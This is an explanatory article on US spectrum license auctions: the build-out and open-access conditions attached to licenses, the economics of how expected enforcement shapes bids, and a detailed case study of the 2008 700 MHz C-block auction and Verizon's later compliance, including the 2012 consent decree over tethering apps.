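# Open-access and build-out conditions on auctioned spectrum licenses

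## How spectrum licenses are auctioned and what conditions come with them

A spectrum license is a time-limited right to transmit on given frequencies in a given area, under rules that a regulator sets. Many governments auction these licenses, and many attach duties to them, such as letting customers use any device, sharing the network with the emergency services, or covering a certain part of the country by a certain date. In the United States, the licenses are sold by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages all non-federal use of spectrum. Its 700 MHz auction (Auction 73), held from January to March 2008, included all three duties. It sold frequencies that television stations had to give up when analog broadcasting ended. Such duties raise economic as well as legal questions, because a company that knows of a duty before it bids can offer less for the license, and may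 later not be held to the duty.

### What a license permits, and why the FCC sells it

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. The FCC therefore first allocates a band of frequencies to a type of service, such as FM radio or mobile phones, and then assigns parts of the band to particular users. *Strong Support for Extending FCC's Auction Authority Exists* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes this process. An exclusive license lets its holder keep everyone else off the assigned frequencies.

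The holder of a spectrum license does not own the frequencies it covers. Under the FCC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a license generally runs for no more than ten years, and under section 1.903 it creates no rights beyond its own "terms, conditions and period". Paying for a license does not change this, because under section 309(j) of the Communications Act, competitive bidding does not diminish the FCC's power to "regulate or reclaim" licenses. Any duty attached to a license is therefore part of what the bidder buys. The FCC must approve the sale of a license to another company, which gives the agency another chance to review any duty still outstanding.

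For most of its history, the FCC gave spectrum licenses away. From 1934 to 1984 it mainly held comparative hearings, in which rival applicants argued their merits before the agency. These were slow and often ended in litigation. From 1984 to 1993 it used lotteries, which were quicker but attracted speculators. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026) quotes a 1997 FCC report on winners who had "no intention of providing service to the public" and hoped to resell their licenses at a windfall profit.

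Congress authorized spectrum auctions in 1993 as part of a deficit-reduction package that passed narrowly, as Allard recounts in *The New Spectrum Auction Law*. Congress wanted revenue, but it also wanted to stop profiteering and "warehousing", which means holding spectrum without using it. According to the Congressional Research Service, auctions and build-out requirements address these problems together, because the highest bidder is a company that values the license and the build-out requirement makes that company use it. Auctions also awarded licenses faster than earlier methods, taking an average of 233 days from application to award, compared with 720 for hearings and 412 for lotteries, according to 1997 FCC figures reported in RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*.

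The FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023. In July 2025, Congress restored it through September 2034 and ordered the FCC to auction another 800 MHz of spectrum.

### How bidding sets the price

Most license terms are set before anyone bids. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) describes a process that starts with planning and rulemaking, followed by auction design and bidder applications, and then bidding. The FCC then checks the winners and grants the licenses, and the money goes to the Treasury.

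Auction 113, a sale of 200 mobile licenses in June 2026, shows how an ascending auction works. Under the FCC's procedures for Auction 113 (2025), each license opened at a minimum price. In each later round the price rose, at first by 10 percent, and each bidder indicated whether it still wanted the license. The price stopped rising when only one bidder remained, so the winner paid roughly the price at which its last rival dropped out, which may be well below the most it would have paid. Prices in the 2008 auction also rose round by round, though the bidding rules were different. The FCC's *Auction 113* results page lists 72 rounds, 17 qualified bidders and seven winners, with every license sold. Net bids came to $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026).

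A winning bid is binding. A bidder that defaults owes the FCC the difference if the next winning bid for the license is lower, plus an additional percentage. No comparable formula sets the penalty for violating a build-out or open-access condition.

A reserve price is the lowest total the seller will accept for a block of spectrum. It keeps public spectrum from selling for too little when few bidders turn up, but it risks leaving the spectrum unsold. Before Auction 113, three commenters asked for an overall reserve, one of them suggesting $3.3 billion. The FCC's staff refused, partly because the auction would have raised no money if bids fell short of the reserve, and partly because a minimum opening bid already works as a reserve on each license. The eventual bids would have met the $3.3 billion reserve. In 2008 the FCC also tied license conditions to the reserve. Certain blocks that fell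 short were to go into a contingent re-auction, a second sale with fewer conditions.

To compare licenses of different sizes, analysts use the price per MHz-pop:

price per MHz-pop = winning bid ÷ (bandwidth in megahertz × population covered)

A hypothetical 10 MHz license covering 500,000 people contains 10 × 500,000 = 5 million MHz-pops, so a winning bid of $2.5 million comes to $0.50 per MHz-pop. A 20 MHz license covering 2 million people contains 40 million MHz-pops. If it sells for $12 million, the buyer pays nearly five times as much in total but only $0.30 per MHz-pop.

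Price per MHz-pop adjusts only for bandwidth and population. In Auction 113, for example, the FCC set opening bids for most licenses at $0.01 per MHz-pop in areas with fewer than 300,000 people and $0.05 in areas with a million or more. A low price on a license with a condition is therefore good evidence that bidders discounted it for the condition only if the comparison license is similar in frequency, location, date, and the existing users the winner has to work around.

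### Three kinds of duty

Some conditions govern conduct. The leading example is the open-platform condition on the C block of the 2008 auction, which lets customers use the devices and applications of their choice, with stated exceptions. A duty like this requires little construction. The main burden on the licensee is losing control over what runs on the network, and disputes are usually about whether the licensee had a good reason for refusing a particular device.

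Other conditions require the licensee to serve a third party. The winner of the D block in 2008 would have had to build a nationwide network shared with emergency services. The cost of meeting that condition depends on what police and fire departments need and what they will pay, neither of which the bidder controls.

The most common condition is the build-out requirement, a duty to cover a set share of the area or population by a set date. The FCC has one for most wireless services, according to GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2014), but their strictness varies. Some rules set percentages, while others require only "substantial service", which the FCC defines as service well above the mediocre level that might just justify renewal. Population targets are often easier to meet than land targets. Because people cluster in cities, a licensee can often reach 40 percent of the population with far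 fewer towers than it would need to cover 40 percent of the land.

### What the FCC can do about a broken duty

The heaviest sanction for missing a construction deadline is automatic termination. Under *Construction and coverage requirements* in the eCFR, the license ends in whole or in part on the day of the missed deadline, without any decision by the FCC, although the FCC may not take the license back in every case. The FCC relies on licensees to report whether they have met the deadline. The 700 MHz rules, *Construction requirements* in the eCFR, include a milder sanction: a licensee that misses its interim deadline has its license term shortened by two years and may also lose some of the area it has not served.

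The FCC can also impose fines, called forfeitures. The Supreme Court upheld them in June 2026 because a forfeiture order does not by itself oblige a company to pay, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department wins a jury trial. Until then, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The fines in that litigation concerned customers' location data and ranged from about $12 million for Sprint to about $80 million for T-Mobile. The seven winners of Auction 113 bid an average of $510 million each, so a fine of that size would not by itself give a company enough reason to meet an expensive obligation.

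Many FCC investigations end in a consent decree instead of a fine. The decree is a settlement between the company and the FCC, often without an admission of wrongdoing.

The FCC can also relax license conditions by extending deadlines or waiving rules. It may grant an extension when the cause of delay is outside the licensee's control. Lack of financing, late ordering of equipment and a pending sale of the license do not count. A waiver excuses a licensee from a rule that remains in force. *Waivers* in the eCFR requires the applicant to show either that applying the rule would not serve its purpose in this case and that relief is in the public interest, or that unusual facts would make the rule unfair, unduly burdensome or contrary to the public interest, or leave the applicant no reasonable alternative. These tests leave the agency a lot of room for judgment. It can also waive the limits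 on extensions, since those are FCC rules too.

### How expected enforcement changes the bids

Bidders should know their duties before they bid. The FCC said in *Connect America Fund, ETC Annual Reports and Certifications, Rural Broadband Experiments* (2016), its order for an auction in which companies competed for subsidies to serve rural areas, that bidding is likely to be more efficient when participants know the performance standards in advance. In a license auction, a bidder that knows of a duty can subtract its expected cost from its bid, so the public pays for the duty through lower revenue.

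A bidder subtracts more for a duty the more likely it thinks the regulator is to make it perform. If the license is worth V to the bidder without the duty, the duty costs C, and the bidder estimates the chance of having to perform at q, it will bid at most about V − qC. (A fuller version would add the fines and legal costs a company risks by holding out.) Suppose company A values a license at $100 million, company B values it at $90 million, and the duty would cost either of them $30 million. The price settles where the bidder with the lower maximum drops out.

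| Situation | A's limit | B's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $100m | $90m | A wins at $90m |
| Both expect full enforcement | $70m | $60m | A wins at $60m |
| Both expect a one-in-three chance of enforcement | $90m | $80m | A wins at $80m |
| A means to comply; B expects a one-in-three chance | $70m | $80m | B wins at $70m |

With full enforcement, the public gives up $30 million in revenue and gets a duty that costs $30 million to perform. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the duty is worth to the public. When both companies expect weak enforcement, revenue falls by only $10 million because the winner will probably escape the duty. The last row is troubling because revenue falls by $20 million, the duty will probably go unperformed, and the license goes to the company that values it less, which won because it took the rule less seriously.

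A license condition should not lower the auction price if it only requires what the company would do anyway. Build-out requirements are partly of this kind, because a carrier earns nothing from a license until it builds a network. They are a burden mainly where there are too few customers to pay for the towers. A strict deadline can also improve the field of bidders by keeping speculators out, but only if they expect it to be enforced. Before Auction 113, one commenter asked for a two-year construction deadline to discourage "speculative bidding"; four others opposed it, and the staff replied that such a change needed a separate rulemaking. Some of the people GAO interviewed worried that extensions create the impression that the FCC will not strictly enforce its requirements, while some licensees and industry associations valued extensions as a way to handle unexpected problems.

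A discount at the auction does not give the winner a reason to meet the license conditions later. Economists treat an auction payment as a sunk cost, which GAO used to explain why auctions have little effect on consumer prices or network construction. The same reasoning applies to those conditions, because once the winner has paid, it compares the cost of complying with the cost of not complying, and its savings on the bid don't change either one.

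### How a duty can end

A duty attached to an auctioned license can meet one of five fates:

- Honored without compulsion: the licensee does what it promised, and the regulator never has to act.
- Enforced: the regulator compels performance or imposes a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of the license.
- Relaxed by waiver or extension: the licensee keeps the license and gets more time or a lighter duty.
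- Removed by sale or settlement: the duty falls away, or changes into something else, when the license passes to a new owner or the regulator settles with the old one.
- Bid away: the duty disappears through the auction itself, because bidders hold back until the seller offers the license without it.

A single license can have more than one of these five outcomes, such as an extension followed by a sale. "Priced in" describes a duty's effect on the bids rather than a sixth outcome, so it can apply whether the licensee later honored the duty or the regulator dropped it.

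The second combination is the expensive one. In the auction where both companies expected full enforcement, A won at $60 million. If the FCC then waives the duty, A has paid $60 million for a license that would have sold for $90 million without the duty. The Treasury loses $30 million, and the public does not get the network or open access that the duty required. In the auction that B won by expecting leniency, a waiver is also unfair to A, which dropped out at $70 million because it expected to have to meet the duty. A would have paid up to $100 million for a license without the duty.

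A waiver can still be the right decision at the time. If the equipment does not exist, taking the license back may only leave the spectrum idle for longer. The FCC can recover part of the loss by asking for something in return, such as faster construction elsewhere. That helps the public but does not compensate the company that lost the auction.

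## The C-block open-device condition and what it did to the bidding

The C block was the largest block in the 2008 auction, with 22 MHz in each of 12 regions, eight of which together cover the 50 states. It was also the only block with the open-platform condition. Verizon Wireless fought the condition at the FCC and in court, then bought almost the entire block. It paid far less per MHz-pop than buyers of the A and B blocks did. One explanation for the gap is the condition, and another is the unusual way the FCC sold the block.

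### From Skype's petition to a license condition

In 2007, American mobile carriers largely controlled which phones and software their customers could use. That February Skype, which made software for internet calls, petitioned the FCC to extend to mobile networks its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which let customers attach their own equipment to the wired telephone network as long as it did no harm. The FCC described the wider dispute in its 2007 order on the 700 MHz band. Critics complained that carriers restricted internet calls and webcams and locked phones to a single network. The agency was also concerned that carriers were making manufacturers disable Wi-Fi. Carriers replied that their restrictions protected the network and that they faced real competition, unlike the telephone monopoly of 1968.

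Skype's petition concerned every mobile network in the country. In the coming auction, the FCC could try openness on a smaller scale by attaching conditions to licenses that nobody yet held. The Public Interest Spectrum Coalition, an alliance of consumer and media groups, asked for an openness condition on at least 30 MHz of the spectrum for sale, and later on all 60 MHz. About 250,000 people sent the FCC short comments supporting open access.

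In a letter of July 9, Google (2007) asked for four separate rules:

- Open applications: customers may download and use any software they like.
- Open devices: customers may use any lawful handset on the network.
- Open services: the licensee must sell network capacity wholesale to resellers, on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.
- Open networks: the licensee must let other companies, such as internet providers, connect their own equipment at any reasonable point.

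Google based its case partly on game-theory scenarios, from which it concluded that established carriers would outbid a newcomer for a large unrestricted block. The carriers already had towers, shops and customers, and a business to protect from competition. A newcomer had no such business, so it had less to lose from an openness rule. Google therefore expected the four rules to attract new bidders and help them win. On this reasoning, the rules were meant partly to reduce what Verizon or AT&T would pay.

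On July 20, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt (2007), told the FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, that Google would bid at least $4.6 billion if the agency adopted all four rules. That amount was the reserve price in the FCC's draft order, and Schmidt took the reserve to be a response to "unsupported claims" about how openness would affect the price. The same day, AT&T, which had opposed openness rules, told the FCC it could support a limited version, under which a new entrant could test an open business model on the C block while AT&T kept its own. Verizon still objected, arguing that an auction should find the company that values the spectrum most, that the rule would burden some licensees but not their competitors, and that it violated carriers' First Amendment rights.

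The FCC adopted the rules on applications and devices on July 31, for the C block only. It justified them mainly by arguing that most customers cannot tell when a carrier is blocking or degrading an application, so carriers gain little by competing on openness. It refused to require wholesale access or interconnection. Under the adopted rules, customers can bring their own phone but still have to buy service from the licensee, and a company without spectrum has no right to resell that service. The refusals also released Google from its pledge, as two of its lawyers, Whitt and Faber (2008), later pointed out in *Cone of silence (finally) lifts on the spectrum auction*, but Google still entered the auction.

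### What the rule requires

The condition is section 27.16 of the FCC's rules. According to the FCC's *Network access requirements for Block C*, it applies only if the first auction of the block met the reserve price. A licensee may not "deny, limit, or restrict" its customers' use of the devices and applications of their choice on its C-block network, with two exceptions. It may refuse a device or application that fails published technical standards that are reasonably necessary to manage or protect the network. It may also refuse where another law or regulation, such as the rules on emergency calls, requires it to.

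The Federal Register summary of the 2007 order gives examples of what the licensee may not do. It may not lock handsets to its own network, disable their features, or charge customers extra for bringing their own device. It may not write standards that block Wi-Fi or other services that compete with its own, or hold outside devices to stricter standards than it uses itself. It also may not exclude an application solely because it would use too much bandwidth.

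The licensee keeps a good deal of control. It chooses the radio technology and can refuse any device that is incompatible with that technology. It can also run its own certification process and restrict devices that would significantly degrade the network. The rule applies only to the C block, so if a phone uses both C-block frequencies and the carrier's older ones, the carrier does not have to open the older ones.

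The complaint procedure matters because much depends on what counts as "reasonable". The licensee must publish its standards no later than it gives them to its preferred suppliers. If it rejects a device, it must explain why and let the applicant amend the request. Under paragraph (f) of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a complainant must first make a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if nobody answered it. The licensee must then prove that its standards are reasonable and that it applied them reasonably. Shifting the burden of proof this way helps complainants, who know much less about the network than the carrier does. Some of this advantage is lost if the licensee relied on industry-wide consensus standards, because its restrictions are then presumed reasonable until someone shows otherwise. The FCC committed to deciding complaints within 180 days.

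Verizon challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on September 10, 2007. RCR Wireless reported that Verizon executives also raised their objections with Martin in person a week later. Verizon argued that the rule violated the First Amendment. The FCC had already answered in its 2007 order that the rule would survive "intermediate scrutiny", a demanding test but less strict than the one for direct censorship. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Reconsideration* (2013) records that Verizon asked the court to dismiss the case on October 22. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, also sued that autumn and later withdrew. Neither case produced a ruling, so companies entered the auction with the condition intact and its constitutionality unsettled.

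### The contingent re-auction

If bids for the C block fell short of its $4.638 billion reserve price, the FCC would offer the block again as soon as possible, at the same reserve price but without the open-platform condition. This was meant to limit how much revenue the public could lose. Frontline Wireless, a start-up that hoped to build the shared public-safety network on the D block, objected that the re-auction would create perverse incentives for bidders. The FCC did not take up Frontline's petition until 2013, long after the C block had sold, and dismissed the objection as moot without ruling on its merits.

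Brusco, Lopomo and Marx (2008), in *The "Google Effect" in the FCC's 700 MHz Auction*, worked out when such incentives arise. In their model, the government sells one license by the same procedure, with an ascending auction at each stage. Ordinary bidders value the license less with the condition than without it, and they all know one another's values.

Suppose that the reserve price is $4.6 billion and that two ordinary bidders have these values:

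| Bidder | Value without the condition | Value with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Top bidder | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| Second bidder | $6 billion | $4 billion |

The top bidder can work through its options as follows:

1. It can buy the restricted license now. The second bidder will not pay $4.6 billion for something it values at $4 billion, so the top bidder wins at the reserve price and gains 5 − 4.6 = $0.4 billion.
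2. It can stay silent. Nobody else bids, and the government offers the license again without the condition. The second bidder now drops out at $6 billion, so the top bidder wins at that price and gains 8 − 6 = $2 billion.

The top bidder therefore waits and the condition is dropped, even though that bidder values the restricted license at more than the reserve price.

A company that has no use for the license but wants the condition to apply could bid $4.6 billion in the first auction. That bid would meet the reserve price and rule out a second auction, so the top bidder would have no reason to wait. It would gain about $0.4 billion by bidding slightly more and nothing by holding back, so it would outbid the company and win the license. The condition would then apply, and the company that wanted it would pay nothing.

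The government receives about $4.6 billion instead of $6 billion, so the condition has to be worth at least $1.4 billion to the public to make up for the lost revenue. The top bidder's gain also falls, from $2 billion to $0.4 billion. Together the two losses come to $3 billion, the amount by which the condition reduces the license's value to the winner. If the company's loss counts as a cost to society, the condition has to be worth at least $3 billion, and the third company's gain should be counted too.

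The top bidder gains by waiting only if no one else will bid the reserve price. If the reserve had been $3.5 billion, the second bidder would have bid in the first auction. The top bidder would have had to outbid it, and the license would have sold with the condition for about $4 billion. The high reserve price, meant to protect revenue, therefore lets the top bidder remove the condition by waiting.

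The third company can't always get the condition for free either. If the top bidder valued the restricted license at only $4.2 billion, nobody would outbid the third company's offer of $4.6 billion. The third company would have to buy the license and resell it at a loss of $0.4 billion, which makes sense only if it values the condition at more than that.

The 2008 auction was more complicated than the model. It included many licenses, and bidders did not know one another's values or even who was bidding, since the FCC kept identities secret until the end. Still, the model predicts that a company in Google's position will either stay out or bid up to the reserve price and then stop.

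### Google meets the reserve price

Companies could bid on the C block region by region or on a package of all eight regions that make up the 50 states. *Auctioning off the FCC's Crown Jewels* (Nadin, 2008) describes the system, which the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt designed and tested on Caltech students. After each round, software compared the best package bid with the sum of the best regional bids. Whichever was higher became "provisionally winning", meaning it would win if nobody bid again. The package suited a newcomer that needed national coverage at once, and a carrier with gaps in its coverage could fill them by bidding on single regions.

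Google was the only company to bid on the 50-state package. Brusco and colleagues followed its bids round by round. Google opened at $1.04 billion on January 24 and had reached $4.29 billion by round 13, on January 30, about $340 million short of the reserve price. The minimum bid for round 14 was $4.87 billion. Google waited through three rounds with no activity on the C block. The FCC's formula reduces the required increase when a license attracts little bidding, so the minimum fell to $4.71 billion. Google bid that amount in round 17, on January 31, and did not bid again.

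The bid bound the eventual winner to the open-platform condition. *Google gets its way with new wireless network* (Lev-Ram, 2008) reported this the same day, although the bidder's name was still secret. Bidding had stalled earlier that week.

Google's account broadly agrees with the model. Whitt and Faber wrote that the company's "top priority" was to reach the reserve price, and that it raised its own bid in ten rounds although nobody was bidding against it. Brusco and colleagues reckon, however, that the regional bids had just overtaken the package in one of those rounds. Whitt and Faber also wrote that Google had been ready to win the licenses at a price somewhat above the reserve. If so, the assumption that Google placed no value on the spectrum is too strong, even though Google stopped bidding where the model predicted.

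Brusco and colleagues estimate that all this cost Google about $13 million, the return it could have earned on its $287 million deposit during the 89 days they assume the FCC held the money.

It is harder to say whether the condition would have survived without Google. Verizon later showed that it was willing to pay more than the reserve price for the restricted licenses, but the top bidder in the example was also willing to, and it still did better by waiting. Verizon would have had the same reason to wait only if it expected no other carrier to meet the reserve price, and nobody outside the company knows what it expected.

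### Verizon's four rounds

Verizon spent the first 26 rounds bidding on the A and B blocks, whose licenses covered smaller areas and carried no open-platform condition. By the end of round 26, the average price of those two blocks had reached $1.86 per MHz-pop, while the C block was at $0.76. On February 4, in rounds 27 to 30, Verizon moved to the C block.

Verizon did not have enough bidding eligibility to bid on all eight regions at once. Each license counted for a fixed number of bidding units, and a company's deposit set how many units it could be active on in any round. The eight regions counted for 281 million units. Verizon had cut its eligibility from 590 million units to 306 million in round 1, and its leading bids on the A and B blocks were using more than half of what remained.

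Package bidding gave Verizon a way around its eligibility limit. A bid used up eligibility in later rounds only if it was provisionally winning. As long as Google's package bid exceeded the sum of the regional bids, Verizon's regional bids remained in effect without using any eligibility units, so Verizon could use the same units for other bids.

| Round | Units free for new bids | What Verizon did on the C block |
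|---|---|---|
| 27 | 127 million | Bid on the Mississippi Valley and Central regions |
| 28 | Not needed | Made no bids and used one of its three activity waivers |
| 29 | 162 million | Bid on the Northeast and Southeast |
| 30 | 164 million | Raised its Southeast bid and bid on the Great Lakes, West, Alaska and Hawaii |

In round 30 the regional bids reached $4.743 billion, about $30 million more than Google's package. All eight of Verizon's bids became provisionally winning at once. That left Verizon with 422 million units of activity against 306 million units of eligibility, so it could not make another bid anywhere unless it first withdrew some of its A and B block bids and risked penalties. It could not answer later bids on Alaska, which Triad 700 won for $1.8 million. Verizon had led on 343 A and B block licenses before it switched, and it finished with 102.

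A determined rival could have exploited this. Brusco and colleagues quote a trade journalist who wrote that only Google and EchoStar still had enough eligibility to challenge Verizon for the C block, and that neither was interested. They consider the claim a little overstated, since Verizon could have withdrawn bids to free up units, but they agree that its position was risky.

At a House subcommittee hearing on April 15, 2008, Harold Feld of the Media Access Project, a member of the public-interest coalition, testified that Verizon had been responding to bids in round 26 that beat Google's package. But the bid records show that the package led until Verizon itself overtook it in round 30. Coleman Bazelon, another witness, said that Verizon had deliberately raised its own bid on the Mississippi Valley license to $1.6 billion, or $2.36 per MHz-pop, to keep others out of the C block. According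 to Brusco and colleagues, the company that kept raising its own bid there was Qualcomm. Verizon matched Qualcomm's final figure in round 27, and Qualcomm dropped out a round later. Bazelon was more convincing when he said that rivals who suspected Verizon had run out of eligibility could test this by outbidding it on A and B licenses and seeing whether it came back.

### How large was the discount?

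A first estimate comes from Verizon's switch in round 27, when the price gap between the blocks was $1.86 − $0.76 = $1.10 per MHz-pop. Brusco and colleagues infer that Verizon valued the C block at about that much less because of all the differences between the licenses, including the open-platform condition. Over 22 MHz and 281 million people, this comes to $6.8 billion, more than the whole block sold for.

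The figure is too high to measure the condition's effect, because $1.86 averages two very different prices, $1.10 for the A block and $2.62 for the B block. At the end of the auction, the A block was at $1.17, the B block at $2.70 and the C block at $0.77. The A and B blocks therefore differed by $1.53 although neither carried the condition, while the A and C blocks differed by only $0.40.

AT&T's existing licenses are a good explanation for the B block's price. The B block lies next to another 12 MHz block that the FCC had sold earlier, where AT&T held many of the licenses. A company that owned both could combine them into a 24 MHz block, and AT&T made the highest bids for a large share of the B block. The A block is therefore the better comparison for the C block, which sold for about 34 percent less, a difference of roughly $2.5 billion over the 50 states.

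Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2008), in *Using Auction Results to Forecast the Impact of Wireless Carterfone Regulation*, tried to control for such differences statistically. They wrote for the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, and do not disclose its funders in the bulletin. They cite their own 2007 bulletin on wireless net neutrality as a counterpoint to the supporters of *Carterfone* rules.

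Their data are the winning bids from the 700 MHz auction and from a 2006 auction of comparable mobile licenses, added up by block for each of the eight regions. Leaving out the C block gives nine blocks and 72 observations. They estimated this equation:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(population) + β₂ ln(MHz) + β₃ (large-region license) + β₄ (2008 auction) + β₅ (B block) + error

The last three variables equal 1 when the description fits and 0 otherwise. In the main version, a license covering 10 percent more people sold for about 13 percent more, and price rose roughly in proportion to bandwidth. Licenses that the FCC sold as large regions sold for 31 percent more. Licenses in the 2008 auction sold for about twice as much as those in 2006, and the B block sold for 169 percent more than the A block.

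Ford and colleagues then used the equation to predict that the C block would have sold for $7.9 billion without the condition. It actually sold for about $4.75 billion, a gap of $3.1 billion, or 40 percent. When they treated the B block as a 24 MHz block, the prediction in two versions rose to about $9 billion and the gap to 48 percent. They attribute the gap to the condition because the C block was the only one in either auction that carried it.

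Ford and colleagues also explain why a carrier would pay less for the licenses. The licensee can't earn revenue by charging extra for outside devices and applications. The FCC also expected it to handle heavy use by adding capacity or by charging for capacity regardless of the application, which Ford and colleagues consider less efficient than managing traffic application by application. The FCC itself had conceded that the condition had "some potential for reducing the monetary value" of the licenses.

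The equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The regions range from Alaska to the entire Northeast, so population alone will explain most of the difference in price between them. The prediction for the C block depends on smaller effects than population.

One of these is the 31 percent premium for large regions. In the 700 MHz auction only the C block consisted of large regions, and the equation excludes that block, so the premium comes entirely from the 2006 auction. It may not carry over to 2008, when the B block, which had the smallest license areas, sold for the most. Removing the premium and changing nothing else lowers the prediction to about $6 billion and the gap to about 21 percent.

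A more serious problem is that the C block was unique in several ways. It was the only block with the condition, the only one of 22 MHz and the only one in the 2008 auction with package bidding. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include a separate variable for the C block, because they could not have distinguished its effect from that of the block's bandwidth. Their 40 percent is whatever the other variables leave unexplained, including the effects of the auction's design.

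Those effects look large. Dividing the winning bids in Ford and colleagues' data by bandwidth gives the following prices for the six mainland regions:

| Region | A block, per MHz | C block, per MHz | C block compared with A block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | $84 million | $23 million | 73% lower |
| Southeast | $51 million | $19 million | 62% lower |
| Great Lakes | $42 million | $50 million | 19% higher |
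| Mississippi Valley | $32 million | $74 million | 134% higher |
| Central | $37 million | $33 million | 11% lower |
| West | $83 million | $15 million | 82% lower |

The C block sold at a steep discount in the West and at more than double the A block's price in the Mississippi Valley. The condition cannot explain this difference, because it was the same everywhere, but the package bid can. Verizon had to match Qualcomm in the Mississippi Valley, while elsewhere it only had to bid enough for the eight bids to total more than Google's package bid of $4.71 billion.

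The same doubt applies to the total, because it shows only where the last rival stopped bidding. Ford and colleagues assume that this rival is another carrier, whose valuation falls by as much as the winner's when the government adds a condition. For the C block, the last rival was Google, which stopped because it had reached the reserve price. The block sold for only 2 percent more than its reserve, while the A block sold for more than twice its reserve and the B block for more than six times. The C-block price therefore shows only that Verizon valued the licenses at $4.74 billion or more with the condition attached.

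Ford and colleagues could reply that the condition itself caused the lack of rivals. AT&T bid on two C-block regions in rounds 18 and 19 and had dropped both bids by round 20, as a carrier that disliked the condition would have done. But AT&T may have had other reasons to leave. A company that wanted only one or two regions could win them only if bids on the other regions also rose enough for the total to beat the package bid. AT&T could also add to its holdings by buying B-block licenses instead. The bids are not enough to determine which reason mattered most.

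Some of the remaining biases would instead make the comparison understate the discount. The C block's construction deadlines were based on population covered, while those for the A and B blocks were based on land covered, which is usually harder to achieve. Holders of A-block licenses later asked for more time because of interference and incompatible equipment. If bidders foresaw these problems, they would have bid less for the A block. Ford and colleagues add that Skype's petition was still pending during the auction. If bidders feared that the FCC would extend openness requirements to every network, they would have bid less for all the blocks, and a comparison between blocks would not capture that reduction.

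Bidders probably paid less because of the condition. Verizon went to court over the rule, which suggests it expected the rule to cost it money, although according to Nadin it had grudgingly promised by the time of the auction to open its network to outside devices anyway. The $3.1 billion probably reflects both the condition and the lack of competition Verizon faced near the end of the sale.

Ford and colleagues also estimate that openness rules for all mobile spectrum would cut network investment by $50 billion over ten years, but this step is much weaker. They convert the 40 percent discount into a 32 percent fall in profitability by assuming that a C-block network would cost $2 billion to build. They then assume, based on five years of accounts from two companies, that investment falls in proportion to profit. Any error in the 40 percent figure carries through to the $50 billion estimate.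 Ford and colleagues recognize that lower revenue does not by itself show that a policy is bad, since better phones and software could be worth more than the Treasury lost, but neither they nor the FCC estimated that benefit.

A different auction could have measured the cost of the condition more directly. Brusco and colleagues propose an "exclusive buyer mechanism", in which companies bid for the unrestricted license and the winner then chooses to take it either without the condition at the price it bid or with the condition at a discount. In the earlier example, the top bidder would accept the condition only for a discount of at least $3 billion, so its choice would show whether the condition cost it more or less than the discount. With this mechanism, a company like Google could no longer impose the condition without buying the license.

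## Whether Verizon kept its network open, 2008 to 2026

Formally, Verizon largely complied with the open-platform condition. It published technical standards for outside devices, and for years it sold phones that customers could take to any compatible network. In 2011, however, it asked an app store to hide apps that let customers avoid one of its fees, and in 2013 it kept a tablet off its network for months even though the tablet worked there. Verizon settled with the FCC over the apps for $1.25 million. The FCC later relaxed the ban on locked phones twice, and since January 2026 Verizon has not had to unlock its phones any sooner than its main competitors do.

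### Google asks for a promise

On May 2, 2008, before Verizon had received its licenses, Google petitioned the FCC to make the grant conditional on a clear commitment to the open-access rule. The law professor Susan Crawford wrote in CircleID's *700 MHz Update* that, according to Google, Verizon had publicly claimed it could exclude its own handsets from the rule. On that reading, customers who brought a phone from elsewhere could run any application, but those who bought one from Verizon might not be able to. Crawford expected few people to pay full price for an outside phone when Verizon sold subsidized ones, so the exemption would have left the rule protecting few customers.

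Paragraph (e) of the rule contradicted Verizon's position, since it covers handsets that the licensee "provides to customers". Verizon replied within days that it had understood the rules before the auction and would of course abide by them, as Gretter (2015) recounts in *Verizon's "Certification Process" and Why the FCC Needs To Take a Stand*. In that reply, the company did not concede Google's point about Verizon's own phones, but the FCC later applied the rule to them.

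Crawford also worried about Verizon's plan to certify devices itself, a process in which she thought "a great deal of mischief is possible". But the first serious dispute was about apps.

### Eleven tethering apps

Verizon launched its 4G network on the C block in December 2010. At the time it charged customers an extra monthly fee for tethering (using a phone as a modem for a laptop or tablet), but some apps let them tether without paying. In April 2011, according to the FCC's *Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless* (2012), Verizon asked the operator of an app store to hide eleven of these apps from its customers, and the operator did so. Free Press (2012), a media advocacy group, identified the operator as Google.

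Free Press staff members Wood and Sridhar took the matter to the FCC in *Complaint of Free Press Against Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless*. RCR Wireless reported that Verizon publicly denied blocking apps in the Android Market, saying that Google managed the store, and mentioned apps that were "essentially network work-arounds". Google had removed the apps, but a carrier can also limit its customers' choice of applications by asking someone else to remove them. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau opened an investigation in October 2011 and questioned Verizon about both the request and the fee.

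The investigation ended on July 31, 2012, with a consent decree. Verizon made a "voluntary contribution" of $1.25 million to the Treasury and agreed to tell the store operator that it no longer objected to the eleven apps. It also accepted a compliance plan for two years:

- A lawyer had to review any message to an app store about whether an app should be available to Verizon's customers.
- Verizon could ask for an app's removal only if it believed in good faith that the app was unlawful or would harm the network, its customers or their devices.
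- Verizon had to report any breach within 15 days of discovering it.
- A senior manager had to file three reports, certified under penalty of perjury, listing every app that a store had removed after hearing from Verizon.

Verizon and the bureau agreed that the decree was not a finding of compliance or noncompliance, although Free Press described the money as payment "for the violation".

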